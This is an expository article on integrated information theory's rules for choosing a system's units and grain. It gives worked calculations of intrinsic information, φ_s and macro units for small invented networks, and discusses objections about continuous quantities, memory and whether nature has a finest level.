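# The grain of conscious systems: how integrated information theory picks a system's units, and why neurons may qualify while simulated neurons may not

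## Grain, units and integrated information

The grain of a system is how finely or coarsely one divides it into units and its time into updates. Neuroscientists can describe a brain as proteins and ion channels, synapses, single neurons, groups of tightly connected neurons or whole regions, and can follow its activity over a millisecond, a tenth of a second or several seconds. They usually choose a grain for convenience. A pharmacologist can work with receptors and a surgeon with regions without either having to show that the other's description is wrong.

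Anyone who claims that consciousness depends on physical causes of a certain kind can't choose units merely for convenience. The claim has to apply to causes among particular units, such as neurons or the ion channels inside them. If it applied at every grain at once, one brain would house a separate mind for each way of dividing it. If it applied at whichever grain an investigator picked, whether the brain was conscious could depend on the investigator's interests.

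Integrated information theory (IIT), which the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi introduced in 2004 and has since revised with many colleagues, contains the most explicit rule for choosing a system's units. Roughly, the units that count are those that make the whole system as irreducible as possible, on a numerical measure calculated from the system's causal workings. The theory divides researchers. Many think a science of consciousness should explain what conscious creatures can do and should not try, as IIT does, to derive how experience feels. Some also doubt the theory's premises because it concludes that a computer could do everything a person does while experiencing nothing.

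### Units, states and interventions

In IIT, a unit is anything that an experimenter could in principle put into a state and then observe. A set of units is called a substrate. The finest units, called micro units, have exactly two states, off and on. Marshall, Findlay and colleagues (2026) argue in *Intrinsic units* that a unit with a third state would need some inner mechanism to tell the third from the second, so it would have parts and could not be a micro unit.

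Causal claims in IIT always concern what happens when an experimenter sets a system's state, not the correlations seen by watching it. Two neurons may fire together every time because a third neuron drives both, yet forcing one of the pair to fire would not change the other.

A substrate's transition probability matrix (TPM) gives the probability of each next state for each present state. An experimenter could build it by setting the substrate to each possible state many times and recording its state one update later. Marshall and colleagues devised a system of two micro units, A and B, that is small enough to write out in full. Each unit behaves like an unreliable AND gate. Its chance of being on at the next update is 0.95 if both units are on now, 0.05 if both are off or only that unit is on, and 0.06 if only its neighbour is on.

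| Present state | Next: both off | Next: only A on | Next: only B on | Next: both on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both off | 0.9025 | 0.0475 | 0.0475 | 0.0025 |
| Only A on | 0.8930 | 0.0470 | 0.0570 | 0.0030 |
| Only B on | 0.8930 | 0.0570 | 0.0470 | 0.0030 |
| Both on | 0.0025 | 0.0475 | 0.0475 | 0.9025 |

Each entry is the product of the two units' separate probabilities, because the units update independently given the present state. The chance that both stay off, for example, is 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.9025. IIT assumes this independence for any complete description of a substrate, on the grounds that units cannot influence one another within a single update.

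Each added unit doubles the number of rows in the table. A table for twenty units needs more than a million rows, and nobody could fill one in for a piece of cortex. The exact values in the IIT literature therefore come from small invented networks like this one, and the theory's implications for brains are extrapolations from them.

A set of units has cause-effect power when it can be affected by other units or by itself, and can affect them in turn. This power appears in the table as differences between rows. If every row were the same, setting the present state would not change the probabilities of the next one. IIT equates physical existence with this power. In *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0*, Albantakis, Barbosa and colleagues (2023) give no further role to intrinsic properties such as mass or charge, because their effects are already reflected in the probabilities. What a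 system's states represent to a user does not matter either. IIT gives the same analysis to any two systems that have the same TPM and are in the same state.

### From features of experience to physical requirements

IIT's requirements for a substrate of consciousness come from a list of features that every experience has. The features are the theory's axioms, and the physical requirements are its postulates.

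| Postulate | Feature of experience | Requirement on the substrate |
|---|---|---|
| Existence | There is an experience at all | Its units have cause-effect power |
| Intrinsicality | It exists for the one who has it | The units have this power over themselves, within the set |
| Information | It is this experience and no other | The present state picks out one cause state and one effect state |
| Integration | It is one whole | The units do this together, in a way that separate parts do not |
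| Exclusion | It contains what it contains, no less and no more | One definite set of units does this |
| Composition | It has structure, as when a hand lies on a book | Subsets of the units have causes and effects of their own, which overlap |

Tononi and Boly (2025), in *Integrated Information Theory*, defend each axiom by asking whether anyone can conceive of an experience that lacks the feature it describes. They argue that someone who tries to imagine a flash and a bang as wholly independent parts of one experience ends up imagining a single "flashbang", which is again a whole. Albantakis and colleagues leave space, time, the self and emotion off the list of axioms because people can conceive of experiences without them, and some people have had such experiences in dreams, in meditation or on drugs.

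The step from the middle column to the right-hand one is weaker, as IIT's proponents acknowledge, and most of what follows depends on it. They call it an inference to a good explanation, and it relies on further assumptions, including that a world exists beyond experience and that to exist physically is to have causal power. A reader can accept that every experience is unified and still doubt that, in a brain, this unity consists of irreducible causal power.

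A system usually has many possible causes, divisions and borders, and the postulates don't determine which to use. Two principles settle the choice. The principle of minimal existence is that "nothing exists more than the least it exists", so a system's unity is judged at the point where it divides most easily. The principle of maximal existence is that "what exists is what exists the most", so when several candidates share units, only the one with the highest score exists as an entity in its own right. Albantakis and colleagues offer both principles as good explanations and do not derive them from the axioms. The second principle matters more for determining grain.

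### Intrinsic information

The information postulate requires one particular cause state and one particular effect state, and to find them one scores every candidate. Write s for the state the system is in now, e for a candidate next state and c for a candidate previous state. In the 2023 formulation the intrinsic information of an effect is

ii_e = p(e | s) × log₂ [ p(e | s) / p(e) ]

and that of a cause is

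ii_c = p(c | s) × log₂ [ p(s | c) / p(s) ]

The terms have the following meanings:

- p(e | s) is the probability that e follows when one sets the system to s, straight from the TPM.
- p(e) is the chance level for e, the average of its probability over all present states with equal weight on each.
- p(s | c) is the probability that the present state follows from c, and p(s) is the average of that probability over all previous states.
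- p(c | s) looks backwards. By Bayes' rule it equals p(s | c) divided by the sum of the same quantity over every possible previous state.

The logarithm measures how far the system raises a probability above chance, and the factor in front measures how well the system concentrates its power on one state. *System Integrated Information* (Marshall, Grasso and colleagues, 2022) gives an example with four reliable units, wired so that each state of the system leads to exactly one state and comes from exactly one. This system scores 4 on both the cause and effect sides. If one unit reaches its usual state only 60% of the time, both scores drop to about 1.95. The logarithm drops only to 3.26, and multiplying it by 0.6 accounts for the rest of the fall. If one unit instead duplicates another's function, the cause score falls to 1.5, because two previous states could have led to the present one.

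The equal weighting in p(e) and p(s) is a substantive choice, since it counts states that the system may hardly ever visit. The theory weights states equally because the score should reflect what the system can do to itself, whereas observed frequencies also depend on the system's surroundings and the period of observation.

In the present state, A and B are both off. The chance level for "both off" as the next state is the average of the first column of the TPM, 0.673. Its probability from the present state is 0.9025, so ii_e = 0.9025 × log₂(0.9025 / 0.673) = 0.383. The other three next states are less likely than chance, so "both off" is the effect state. On the cause side, the logarithm is the same, but the backward probability is only 0.9025 / 2.691 = 0.335, because three of the four possible previous states are almost equally likely to lead to "both off". This gives ii_c = 0.142, slightly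 more than the 0.136 for each state with one unit on, so "both off" is also the cause state.

### The minimum partition and φ_s

Two units that have no effect on each other could still score high on intrinsic information, so a separate test is needed for integration, or whether the units work as one system. The test cuts the system and measures how much is lost. The cut, called a partition, divides the units into two or more parts and severs each part's inputs from the rest, its outputs to the rest, or both. Severing a connection means replacing it with noise, so that the receiving unit behaves as though the sending unit were equally likely to be off or on.

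Let θ be a partition, p_θ a probability after the cut, and e′ and c′ the effect and cause states already chosen. Then

φ_e(θ) = p(e′ | s) × log₂ [ p(e′ | s) / p_θ(e′ | s) ]

φ_c(θ) = p(c′ | s) × log₂ [ p(s | c′) / p_θ(s | c′) ]

with negative values counted as zero. These are the earlier formulas with the cut system in place of chance. A system has to have both causes and effects within itself, so by the principle of minimal existence its score for a given cut is the smaller of the two:

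φ_s(θ) = min { φ_c(θ), φ_e(θ) }

It remains to find the weakest link. Simply taking the cut with the lowest φ_s(θ) would be unfair, because a cut that severs few connections tends to lose little. In a system of four units, cutting one unit's inputs severs three possible connections, while cutting two pairs apart in both directions severs eight. So one divides φ_s(θ) by the number of possible connections that the cut severs, which is also the largest value φ_s(θ) could reach. The cut with the lowest ratio is the minimum partition, θ′. System integrated information is then the undivided value at that cut:

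φ_s = φ_s(θ′)

The pair of units can be cut in only a few ways. Cutting the connection from B to A replaces B's input to A with noise, so A's chance of staying off becomes the average of 0.95 and 0.94, or 0.945, while B's remains 0.95. The probability of "both off" falls from 0.9025 to 0.8978, which gives φ_e = 0.0069 and φ_c = 0.0026, so the cut scores 0.0026 for one severed connection. Cutting from A to B gives the same result by symmetry. Cutting in both directions lowers the probability to 0.8930 and gives φ_e = 0.0137 and φ_c = 0.0051, or 0.0026 for each of two connections. When the scores per connection tie, the rule selects the partition with the larger value before division by the number of connections. This gives φ_s = 0.005, the figure that Marshall and colleagues report in *Intrinsic units*.

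The number is tiny, even though the units have a strong joint function, because both units are off. In that state, a neighbour coming on would change a unit's chance of being on by only one percentage point, so cutting the connection loses almost nothing. When both units are on, the connection matters much more, because noise from the neighbour would lower a unit's chance of staying on from 0.95 to 0.5, and the same calculation gives φ_s of about 1.67. IIT assigns its values to a system in a particular state, so the same wiring can have very different values from one moment to the next.

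φ_s also depends on how a system's units are connected. If one part receives input from the rest but sends nothing back, a one-way cut through its outputs changes nothing, so φ_s is zero. Marshall, Grasso and colleagues compared three systems of four noisy units. φ_s was 48.1% of the intrinsic information in a ring with no weak point, 21.2% in two tightly connected pairs with weak links between them, and 10.0% in a tightly connected trio with one loosely attached unit. The researchers call such weak points fault lines, and large systems have more places for them to occur.

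These steps remain in the current theory, but *Intrinsic Cause–Effect Power* (Mayner, Marshall and Tononi, 2026) adds an upper limit on φ_s that makes it zero for any fully deterministic system.

### Complexes and background conditions

A complex is a set of units with higher φ_s than every set that overlaps it, and IIT takes complexes to be the substrates of consciousness. Finding one therefore requires calculating φ_s for smaller and larger candidate sets too. The units outside each candidate set are its background conditions.

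The pair shows how background units affect a system's score. To score A alone, IIT treats B as background and, on the effect side, holds it in its present state, which is off. A's chance of being on next is then 0.05 whether A is on or off now, so A makes no difference to itself and its φ_s is zero. If B were on, switching A from off to on would raise that chance from 0.06 to 0.95. B would still add nothing to the score directly, but A's power over itself would depend almost entirely on B being on. On the cause side, the background's previous state is unknown, so the calculation averages over its possible states, weighting each by how well it accounts for the present state of the whole substrate.

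B alone also scores zero, so of these candidates the pair, at 0.005, is the complex. In larger systems, a complex's border can separate connected units. In a network of three noisy units that Albantakis and colleagues analyse, one pair has a φ_s of 0.17. One member of that pair has 0.04 alone, and all three units together have 0.13, so the third unit is excluded even though it is connected to the other two.

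Once the first complex is identified, its units are excluded and the search repeats among the rest. Marshall, Grasso and colleagues ran this search on eight units and found three complexes: a single unit with a strong connection to itself (integrated information 0.49), a ring of five (0.12) and a noisy pair (0.06). The ring shows why a complex can have sharp borders. Its strong connections run in a loop through all five units. In any shorter run of units along the loop, the first receives no strong input from the others, so cutting its inputs makes little difference. Integrated information therefore stays low until the fifth unit closes the loop.

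### φ_s and Φ

IIT uses φ_s to determine which units form a complex and Φ, or big phi, to measure how much consciousness the complex has. The composition postulate bases Φ on the cause and effect that each subset of the complex's units has within the complex. A subset contributes a distinction if its cause and effect are irreducible and agree with the cause and effect states of the whole. A relation exists where the causes or effects of distinctions overlap on the same units in the same state. Φ is the sum of the integrated information of all the distinctions and relations. The structure they form is supposed to account for what the experience is like.

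A complex with higher φ_s can have fewer distinctions and relations than one with lower φ_s. In the network of eight units, the single unit has about four times the φ_s of the ring. But by Tononi and Boly's bounds, a complex of n units can have at most 2ⁿ − 1 distinctions and 2^(2ⁿ − 1) − 1 relations, so a single unit can have only one of each, while five units can have 31 distinctions and over two billion relations. Tononi and Boly expect a brain to contain one large main complex and a great many tiny ones that would not be conscious in any meaningful sense.

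The rule selects the candidate set with the highest φ_s, which does not guarantee that this set has more Φ than the overlapping sets it excludes. A small, tightly integrated set could in principle exclude a larger one with a far richer structure.

### Why exclusion has to settle grain

All these calculations start from a transition probability matrix (TPM), which depends on a choice of units and of how long an update lasts. Describing the same tissue as neurons over 100 milliseconds gives a different TPM from describing it as synapses over one millisecond, which changes every φ_s value and may move the border of the complex. A complex therefore has no definite border until its units are determined.

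The exclusion postulate rules out each grain having its own complexes with their own borders. Complexes may not overlap, and a system of neurons overlaps with the system of ion channels within those neurons because both occupy the same substrate. Marshall, Findlay and colleagues connect this ban with a rule against double counting, under which the causal power of a micro unit should count towards only one entity, and only once. If the ban applies to a set of neurons and the same set with one neuron added, it is hard to see why it should not also apply to a set of neurons and their parts. Critics object to the ban itself, but IIT already needs it to fix borders, and extending it to grain takes no new principle. The theory therefore selects the grain with the highest φ_s, for the same reason that it selects the border with the highest φ_s.

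Distinctions and relations are causes and effects of subsets of units, so a complex of regions and a complex of neurons would have different structures, different values of Φ and, if IIT is right, different experiences. Tononi and Boly accept that many grains will be useful for neuroscience, ranging in size from proteins to groups of neurons and in duration from the opening of a channel to a person's response time, but they hold that only one grain affects how things feel.

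This search for a maximum needs a finite number of units and a finest grain, so Tononi and Boly assume that the substrate has both, and that the finest grain updates in discrete steps. Neither assumption describes a feature of experience or comes from established physics. Without a finest grain, there would be no micro TPM to start from and no guarantee that one grain scores higher than all the others.

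In practice, Marshall, Grasso and colleagues in 2022 used a single grain for simplicity and searched only for the borders of complexes. This restriction matters even for the pair of AND gates. A and B form a complex with a φ_s of 0.005 when compared only with A alone and B alone. But the 2023 formulas give a much higher φ_s to a single coarser unit made of both gates, with one off state and one on state.

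## How a coarser unit is built from finer ones

Scoring the two AND gates as one coarser unit requires specifying when that unit is on, how long it takes to update, and how likely it is to switch from each state to the other. *Intrinsic units* gives rules for doing this with any grouping of finer units.

### The parts of the definition

A macro unit is a two-state unit made from several finer units, several finer updates, or both. Marshall and colleagues specify a macro unit J by four things:

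- its constituents, the micro units that make it up;
- its update grain, τ, the number of micro updates that make up one update of J;
- its mapping, g, a rule that assigns "off" or "on" to every possible sequence of constituent states over τ updates;
- its share of the background, the outside units that may carry J's influence to other units during a long update.

In integrated information theory (IIT), building a coarser unit from finer ones is described as grouping "over units" and "over updates" rather than over "space" and "time", because IIT does not assume that spacetime is fundamental. The units of one complex can have different grains. A complex could in principle consist of one micro unit and two macro units, one made from four micro units over a single update and the other from two micro units over ten updates.

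When τ is greater than one, the macro unit's state summarises the last τ micro updates. This window moves forward one micro update at a time, so the macro state can change at any micro update.

### Why exactly two states

Under IIT, a unit made from the two gates cannot have four states, even though the gates have four joint states, because the cuts that test integration run only between units. If a macro unit had four states, the mechanisms that distinguish them would lie inside it, among its micro units. Those mechanisms would add to the score, but no cut at the macro grain could test whether they worked together.

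The number of states a coarser unit can have could greatly affect its score. Ten unconnected micro units that each reliably keep their own state have a φ_s of zero as a system, since cutting them apart changes nothing. If we could treat them as a single unit with 1,024 states, the 2023 formulas would give that unit a score of 10. A two-state unit cannot score more than 1 by itself, however many parts it has.

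The rule applies only to the units that make up a complex, so experimenters can still learn a great deal by recording a neuron's firing rate on a scale of a hundred values. Marshall and colleagues predict that if neurons were the units, a change in the rate or timing of a neuron's spikes would leave experience unchanged unless it switched the neuron from one macro state to the other. This would hold even if the change had clear effects on the rest of the brain.

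### Counting the mappings

With n two-state constituents and τ updates, there are 2^(τn) possible sequences of constituent states. A mapping labels each sequence off or on, so there are 2^(2^(τn)) ways to do it. Two of them have to go, the one that labels every sequence off and the one that labels every sequence on, because either would leave the macro unit with a single state. The number of usable mappings is therefore

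2^(2^(τn)) − 2

| Constituents (n) | Updates (τ) | Sequences | Mappings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 4 | 14 |
| 3 | 1 | 8 | 254 |
| 4 | 1 | 16 | 65,534 |
| 2 | 2 | 16 | 65,534 |
| 4 | 2 | 256 | about 10^77 |

In IIT, the right mapping is the one that gives the system containing the unit its highest φ_s, so the investigator does not choose it. Even with four constituents and two updates, there are too many possible mappings to try them all.

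Intermediate units reduce the number of possible mappings. A meso unit is a macro unit that serves as a constituent of a coarser one. Suppose that four micro units, I, J, K and L, form two meso units, one from I and J and the other from K and L, and that the two meso units form a macro unit. Over single updates, each of the three groupings has 14 mappings, so there are at most 14 × 14 × 14 = 2,744 combinations, compared with 65,534 mappings for a macro unit built directly from the four micro units. Update grains multiply from one level to the next. If a meso update lasts four micro updates and a macro update lasts two meso updates, the macro unit's state depends on eight micro updates.

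The highest-scoring construction again determines whether a macro unit has meso units inside it. A unit built directly from micro units has more mappings to choose from, but a large set of micro units is less likely to be integrated as a whole. Marshall and colleagues expect many large complexes to have units built in levels. They conjecture that large systems can be complexes only because of such hierarchies, which are common in living things.

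### No unit may count twice

Long updates create a problem that does not arise at the micro grain. When a macro update spans several micro updates, a signal from one unit to another can pass through a third unit on the way, whereas within one micro update it can only pass directly.

Imagine three macro units, P, Q and R, and a micro unit x that is one of Q's constituents. During one macro update a signal goes from P to x and from x on to R. If the calculation credited P with this effect on R, x would count once as a part of Q and once more as a go-between for P. IIT's ban on double counting excludes that. Within one complex, a micro unit may not be

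- a constituent of two macro units,
- in the background share of two macro units, or
- a constituent of one macro unit and a go-between for another.

In symbols, if U^J is the set of J's constituents and W^J its share of the background, then for any two units J and K of the same complex

(U^J ∪ W^J) ∩ (U^K ∪ W^K) = ∅

Background units outside the complex may act as intermediaries, but each for only one macro unit. The background is divided among the macro units in whichever way gives the complex the highest φ_s. The one-unit limit applies only within a complex, where the units' power adds up to the power of the whole. Two complexes may therefore use the same background unit, and one complex may serve as background for another. Because of the limit, the effects of P and Q can combine only in another unit of the complex, not in its background.

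### From a micro table to a macro table

Once the macro units are defined, they need their own TPM. Marshall and colleagues calculate it in four steps, because running the micro TPM forward for τ updates and translating the result into macro states would allow the double counting just described. They carry out steps 1 to 3 separately for each macro unit R whose next state is in question.

**The first step discounts connections that are extrinsic to the system.** R's own constituents keep all their inputs. Constituents of the other macro units, and background units in no macro unit's share, receive noise in place of all their inputs, so each behaves as it would on average over all states of the substrate. A background unit in P's share keeps its inputs from P's constituents and from the rest of P's share, and receives noise in place of its other inputs. In the example above, x now passes nothing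 from P to R. The present state of x can still affect R directly, but that effect counts as Q's. The calculation of Q's next state includes P's full effect on Q.

**Step 2.** Step 1 gives a table of probabilities for one micro update. Multiplying these probabilities along a path gives the probability of any sequence of τ micro states from a given starting state.

**Step 3: average over the background.** This works as it does for micro units, except that for causes the average is over the states the background could have been in τ updates ago. This step comes after step 2 so that the background is fixed only at the start and can change during the macro update. If it stayed fixed throughout, it could not carry a signal from one macro unit to another.

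**Step 4: compress to macro states.** For each micro state the system may start from, the chance that R will be on is the sum of the probabilities of all the sequences that g maps to "on". Averaging these chances over the micro states compatible with each present macro state, counting every compatible sequence equally, gives the chance for that macro state. Multiplying the probabilities for the separate macro units then gives the table for the whole system and removes any correlation that comes only from shared inputs.

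In effect, an experimenter sets a macro unit to "on" by setting its parts to each of the sequences that count as "on", equally often. The calculation of φ_s then proceeds exactly as it does for micro units, with no further reference to the parts. When no units are grouped, steps 1, 2 and 4 change nothing, and the procedure is the same as the ordinary one.

### The two gates as one unit

The pair of AND gates, A and B, is the smallest system that can score highest at a coarser grain. A single micro unit cannot, because it is already one unit and grouping several of its updates only accumulates noise.

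Let α be a macro unit with constituents A and B, an update grain of one, and a mapping that makes α on only when both gates are on. Because there are no other units and only one update, steps 1 to 3 change nothing, and only the compression remains.

If α is on, both gates are on, and the chance that both stay on is 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.9025. If α is off, the gates may be in any of three states. If both are off, the chance that both will be on next is 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025. In each of the two states with one gate on, it is 0.05 × 0.06 = 0.0030. These three chances average 0.0028.

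| Present state of α | Next: off | Next: on |
|---|---|---|
| Off | 0.9972 | 0.0028 |
| On | 0.0975 | 0.9025 |

So α tends strongly to keep whatever state it is in. Both gates are off at present, which makes α off. The chance level for "off" is the average of the first column, 0.5473, and the effect value is

ii_e = 0.9972 × log₂(0.9972 / 0.5473) = 0.863

On the cause side the logarithm is the same, 0.865. The factor in front is the backward probability that α was off before, which is 0.9972 / (0.9972 + 0.0975) = 0.911, so

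ii_c = 0.911 × 0.865 = 0.788

A single unit has no parts to cut at its own grain, so its φ_s is the smaller of these values, 0.788. This is the published figure, compared with 0.005 for A and B as two micro units.

The other mappings score worse. Swapping the labels "off" and "on" doesn't change the score, so the 14 mappings represent only seven ways of sorting the four joint states into two groups. The same formulas give the following scores.

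| α is on when | φ_s of α |
|---|---|
| Both gates are on | 0.788 |
| A is on, whatever B does (or the reverse) | 0.253 |
| At least one gate is on | 0.162 |
| Exactly one gate is on | 0.004 |
| A is on and B is off (or the reverse) | 0.001 |

Giving α a longer update does not raise φ_s. Suppose that α lasts two micro updates and takes its state from the second. The gates can start and end "both on" by staying on throughout, with a probability of 0.9025 × 0.9025, or by leaving that state and returning to it, which adds very little. The total is 0.815, and the probability of going from "off" to on rises to 0.0051. Both rows of the table move towards chance, and φ_s falls to about 0.64.

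The rise from 0.005 to 0.788 comes from treating the two gates as one unit and compressing their four joint states into two, since the gates themselves have not changed. When they are one unit, no cut can reduce their intrinsic information of 0.142 to 0.005, which accounts for a factor of about 28. Compression accounts for the remaining factor of between five and six. As separate gates, their present state could have come from any of three previous states with almost equal probability, whereas α was almost certainly off before. Compression also changes the chance level, because α's two states count equally, which gives "both on" half the weight instead of a quarter. If the four joint states kept equal weights, the chance level for "off" would be 0.772 and the effect value only 0.37.

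A set of units may become a macro unit only if it is already more irreducible than anything one can build from its parts. This requirement limits when the weakest connection can be shielded from the cut, which might otherwise seem like a trick. A and B meet it because their irreducibility together is 0.005, while each gate's alone is zero.

A revised formula reverses the result of this example. Mayner and colleagues, including Marshall and Tononi, who also co-wrote *Intrinsic units*, published it in the same month as that paper. They hold that a system must leave itself real alternatives as well as favour one of them, so they cap φ_s at the logarithm of one over the probability of the favoured state. α will stay off with a probability of 0.9972, so its cap is log₂(1 / 0.9972), or about 0.004. That is just below the pair's 0.005, so the two micro gates now score higher than the macro unit.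 In the preprint of their paper, Mayner and colleagues varied the gates' error rate, which is 0.05 here, and reported that α scores higher than the pair only when the rate exceeds 0.096. Macro units can therefore still score higher than their micro units, but a macro unit that is too predictable now loses. A single unit that keeps either of its states with equal reliability scores at most 0.427, when it does so 74.4% of the time, so no unit of this kind can reach 0.788.

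### Whether there is a bottom level

The procedure starts from a complete transition probability matrix (TPM) for two-state micro units. The most basic objection is that nature may not contain units that such a matrix describes.

Barrett and Mediano (2019), in *The Phi measure of integrated information is not well-defined*, argued that a quantity supposed to be as fundamental as mass or charge must have a value for every physical system. IIT takes a maximum over all grains, so if the calculation fails at even one grain, the maximum is undefined. They were criticizing the 2014 version of the theory, and their objection that it relied on an arbitrary measure of distance between states no longer applies, because the 2023 formulas compare probabilities of one particular state. Their other two objections concern continuous quantities and memory, and Barrett, Milinkovic and colleagues (2026), in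 *Integrated information theory: the good, the bad and the misunderstood*, raise both against the current version.

IIT's equal weighting of states makes sense for a finite list of them, but not for a quantity with infinitely many values and no sharp limits, such as the voltage across a neuron's membrane. One could divide the voltage into bands, but would then have to show that the scores do not grow without limit as the bands become narrower, which Barrett, Milinkovic and colleagues consider uncertain. The two-state rule partly addresses this, because extra bands have to become extra units, which cuts can separate, rather than extra states of one unit. But this does not prove that the scores stay bounded.

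The complaint about memory is that a TPM gives the next state's probability from the present state alone, while at many grains the past matters too. Barrett and Mediano illustrate this with a random walk, a number that goes up or down by one at each step with equal chance. Suppose we record only whether the number is above some threshold. The chance that it will still be above the threshold at the next step depends on how far above it is now, which was not recorded. Brain activity has this kind of memory at many levels, from currents in single ion channels to electrical rhythms measured at the scalp. Barrett, Milinkovic and colleagues conclude that the theory gives no output for brains.

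That conclusion looks too strong, since the four-step procedure handles memory at coarse grains as long as there is a finite, memoryless level underneath. The unit α is an example. Just after α switches off, one gate is usually still on, and the chance that α comes back on at the next update is about 0.0030. After a long spell off, both gates are usually off and the chance is about 0.0025. Viewed on its own, then, α behaves in a way that depends on its history. The procedure still gives one figure, 0.0028, because step 4 sets the gates to each compatible state equally often, however α came to be off. The procedure fails for the random walk only because the number has no upper limit, so the positions above the threshold cannot all be given equal weight. Whether memory or continuity is a problem therefore depends on whether a finite bottom level exists.

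Established physics gives little reason to expect a finest grain. General relativity, electromagnetism and the standard model of particle physics all describe continuous fields in continuous time. Space and time may turn out to be discrete at the Planck scale, far below what experiments can reach, but Barrett, Milinkovic and colleagues point out that the case for IIT does not rest on that possibility. They would prefer to rewrite the theory for fields, with the brain's electromagnetic field as the substrate and neurons as the scaffolding that shapes it. Barrett and Mediano note that a formula for the integrated information of a field would remove the problem of choosing a grain. Nobody has found one, and they accept that the rewritten theory would put less weight on mechanisms and more on the shape of the physical state at an instant, which would be a large change for a theory that equates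 existence with causal power.

IIT's proponents reply that the bottom level is a working assumption. Albantakis and colleagues call it operational reductionism, or atomism: ideally, one accounts for everything that exists in terms of the smallest units one can manipulate and observe. They grant that no causal model people use in practice will be complete or made of the smallest units. This is reasonable advice for a modeller, but it is harder to reconcile with the claim that a system has one true grain whatever an investigator does, because "the smallest units one can manipulate" seems to depend on the investigator. If it means the smallest units anyone could manipulate in principle, it is a claim about nature and needs support from physics.

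Some of the theory's proponents have tried to connect it to quantum mechanics. *Measuring the integrated information of a quantum mechanism* (Albantakis, Prentner and Durham, 2023) extends one part of the theory's mathematics, the integrated information of a subset of units, to small systems of qubits, the two-state units of quantum computers. It replaces the TPM with the operator that describes how the qubits evolve. It also relaxes the assumption that units update independently, because entangled qubits have correlations that separate probabilities for each qubit cannot reproduce.

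One test of the method used a CNOT gate, which flips its second qubit if the first is on. For an ordinary input, with the first qubit on and the second off, the results match those for the equivalent classical gate. The first qubit has an effect of its own with an integrated information of 1, and so do the two together. When the gate produces a fully entangled pair, the pair has an integrated information of 2 and neither qubit has any alone, a pattern that depends on entanglement. So IIT's measures can apply to quantum systems with a finite number of states, though this does not yet cover continuous fields.

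Albantakis, Prentner and Durham's work is far from providing a bottom level from which the four steps could start. It does not include φ_s, so it cannot identify complexes. IIT requires a unit to have a definite state of its own, which a qubit entangled with its surroundings lacks. It is also unclear whether a qubit remains the same unit from one update to the next, as a neuron does. The most direct obstacle to building macro units is that quantum gates are reversible and AND gates are not. Building an AND gate from qubits requires helper qubits that keep track of the input. IIT's analysis may not simply ignore these, and in general it cannot treat them as a fixed background either. The work leaves open how irreversible gates, such as A and B, might arise from reversible ones.

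Measurement raises a further difficulty. The 2026 revision makes it more pressing, because Mayner and colleagues need some indeterminism at the most fundamental level and cite, as an example, theories in which quantum states collapse at random. A state that follows a collapse or a measurement could have come from infinitely many earlier states. Albantakis, Prentner and Durham know of no way to assign probabilities to those earlier states, and without those probabilities the cause value can't be calculated. They add that if quantum systems turn out to have little or no cause information, coarser units could score highest. That would suit the theory, but it has not yet been shown.

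The arithmetic for A and B is still exact, because they are the finest units in their invented world. For a real brain, Marshall and colleagues say, their principles can at most guide the search for candidate units. In practice, a modeller has to choose a finest level and treat its units as if they were the finest in nature. Those units then qualify automatically, because the model contains no parts to compare them with. A model that starts from neurons therefore cannot show that neurons are the right units. Any test of that claim has to include at least some of what is inside neurons.

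## Why a unit must be more irreducible than any of its parts

Once a model includes the parts inside neurons, a modeller can group them in a great many ways. Four ion channels in one cell might form a unit, but on paper, two channels in that cell and two in another person's brain might also form one. IIT has to exclude groupings that span two brains, and low scores aren't enough to do so, because some absurd groupings score very well.

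### The test for a unit

Marshall and colleagues test the constituents of a candidate unit as a system in their own right. Let J be the candidate, v the present state of its constituents, U^J the micro units that make it up, W^J its share of the background and τ_J its update grain. J qualifies only if

φ_s(v) > 0

φ_s(v) > φ_s(v′) for every other valid system that fits inside J, where v′ is that system's present state

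A system fits inside J if its micro units come only from U^J, its background comes only from W^J, and none of its units has a longer update than τ_J. It is valid if its own units have passed the same test and obey the rule against sharing micro units. Marshall and colleagues call constituents that meet both conditions "maximally irreducible within".

The test uses the joint score of a unit's constituents, not the score of the finished unit. The two AND gates, A and B, qualify on their joint score of 0.005. Their score of 0.788 as the single unit α is excluded, because if α counted among the systems inside itself, its 0.788 would beat the gates' 0.005 and α would fail the test. But α is counted when testing anything larger, so a unit built from A, B and a third gate would need constituents with a joint score above 0.788.

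The condition on time requires a unit with a long update to be more irreducible than any smaller set of its parts, whether that set is measured over the same update or any shorter one. If a neuron is a unit over 100 milliseconds, its parts as a whole must be more irreducible than any smaller set of them is over one, ten or 100 milliseconds. Whether real neurons meet this condition depends on their biology.

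A unit has to be more irreducible only than what lies within it, while a complex must also be more irreducible than larger sets that contain it and sets that share only some of its units. Marshall and colleagues explain that the theory maximizes the irreducibility of the complex, so the borders of its units should fall wherever they make the complex most irreducible. Applying the complex's test to units would also mean that no complex could contain a macro unit. A complex overlaps the constituents of each of its units, so it must be more irreducible than they are, and those constituents could not also be more irreducible than every larger system.

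### Nothing comes from nothing

Marshall and colleagues illustrate the rule with four micro units at the corners of a square, all currently off. Each has a 0.05 chance of being on at the next update. That chance rises by 0.05 if the unit itself is on now, and by 0.6 if its horizontal neighbour is on. They then vary how much the unit's vertical neighbour raises the chance.

| Boost from vertical neighbour | φ_s of a single unit | φ_s of a vertical pair | Can the pair be a unit? |
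|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.024 | 0 | No |
| 0.01 | 0.024 | 0.005 | No |
| 0.25 | 0.023 | 0.17 | Yes |

A single unit scores slightly above zero because its state has a small effect on its own next state. With the other units off, its probability of being off next is 0.95 if it is off now and 0.90 if it is on. Without vertical links, a cut between vertical neighbours removes no connection, so the pair scores zero. With very weak links, the pair scores 0.005, the same as the two AND gates, but it does not qualify as a unit because each member scores higher alone. By the 2023 formulas, a vertical pair starts to qualify when the boost from a vertical link is just under 0.05, about as large as the boost a unit gets from its own state.

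The square with no vertical links consists of two separate circuits, the top row and the bottom row, each with a φ_s of 0.61. If we treat the left column as one macro unit and the right column as another, each on when at least one of its two members is on, the same formulas give this two-unit system a φ_s of 0.79. Because this is higher than the value for either row, without the rule IIT would have to conclude that two unconnected circuits are one entity.

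The score is high because cuts at the macro grain can run only between units. The only available cut separates left from right, across the strong horizontal links. No cut separates top from bottom, although nothing connects them. The same method could pair each neuron in one brain with its counterpart in an identical brain elsewhere. Marshall and colleagues call this building something out of nothing, or, when the links are very weak, out of "nearly nothing".

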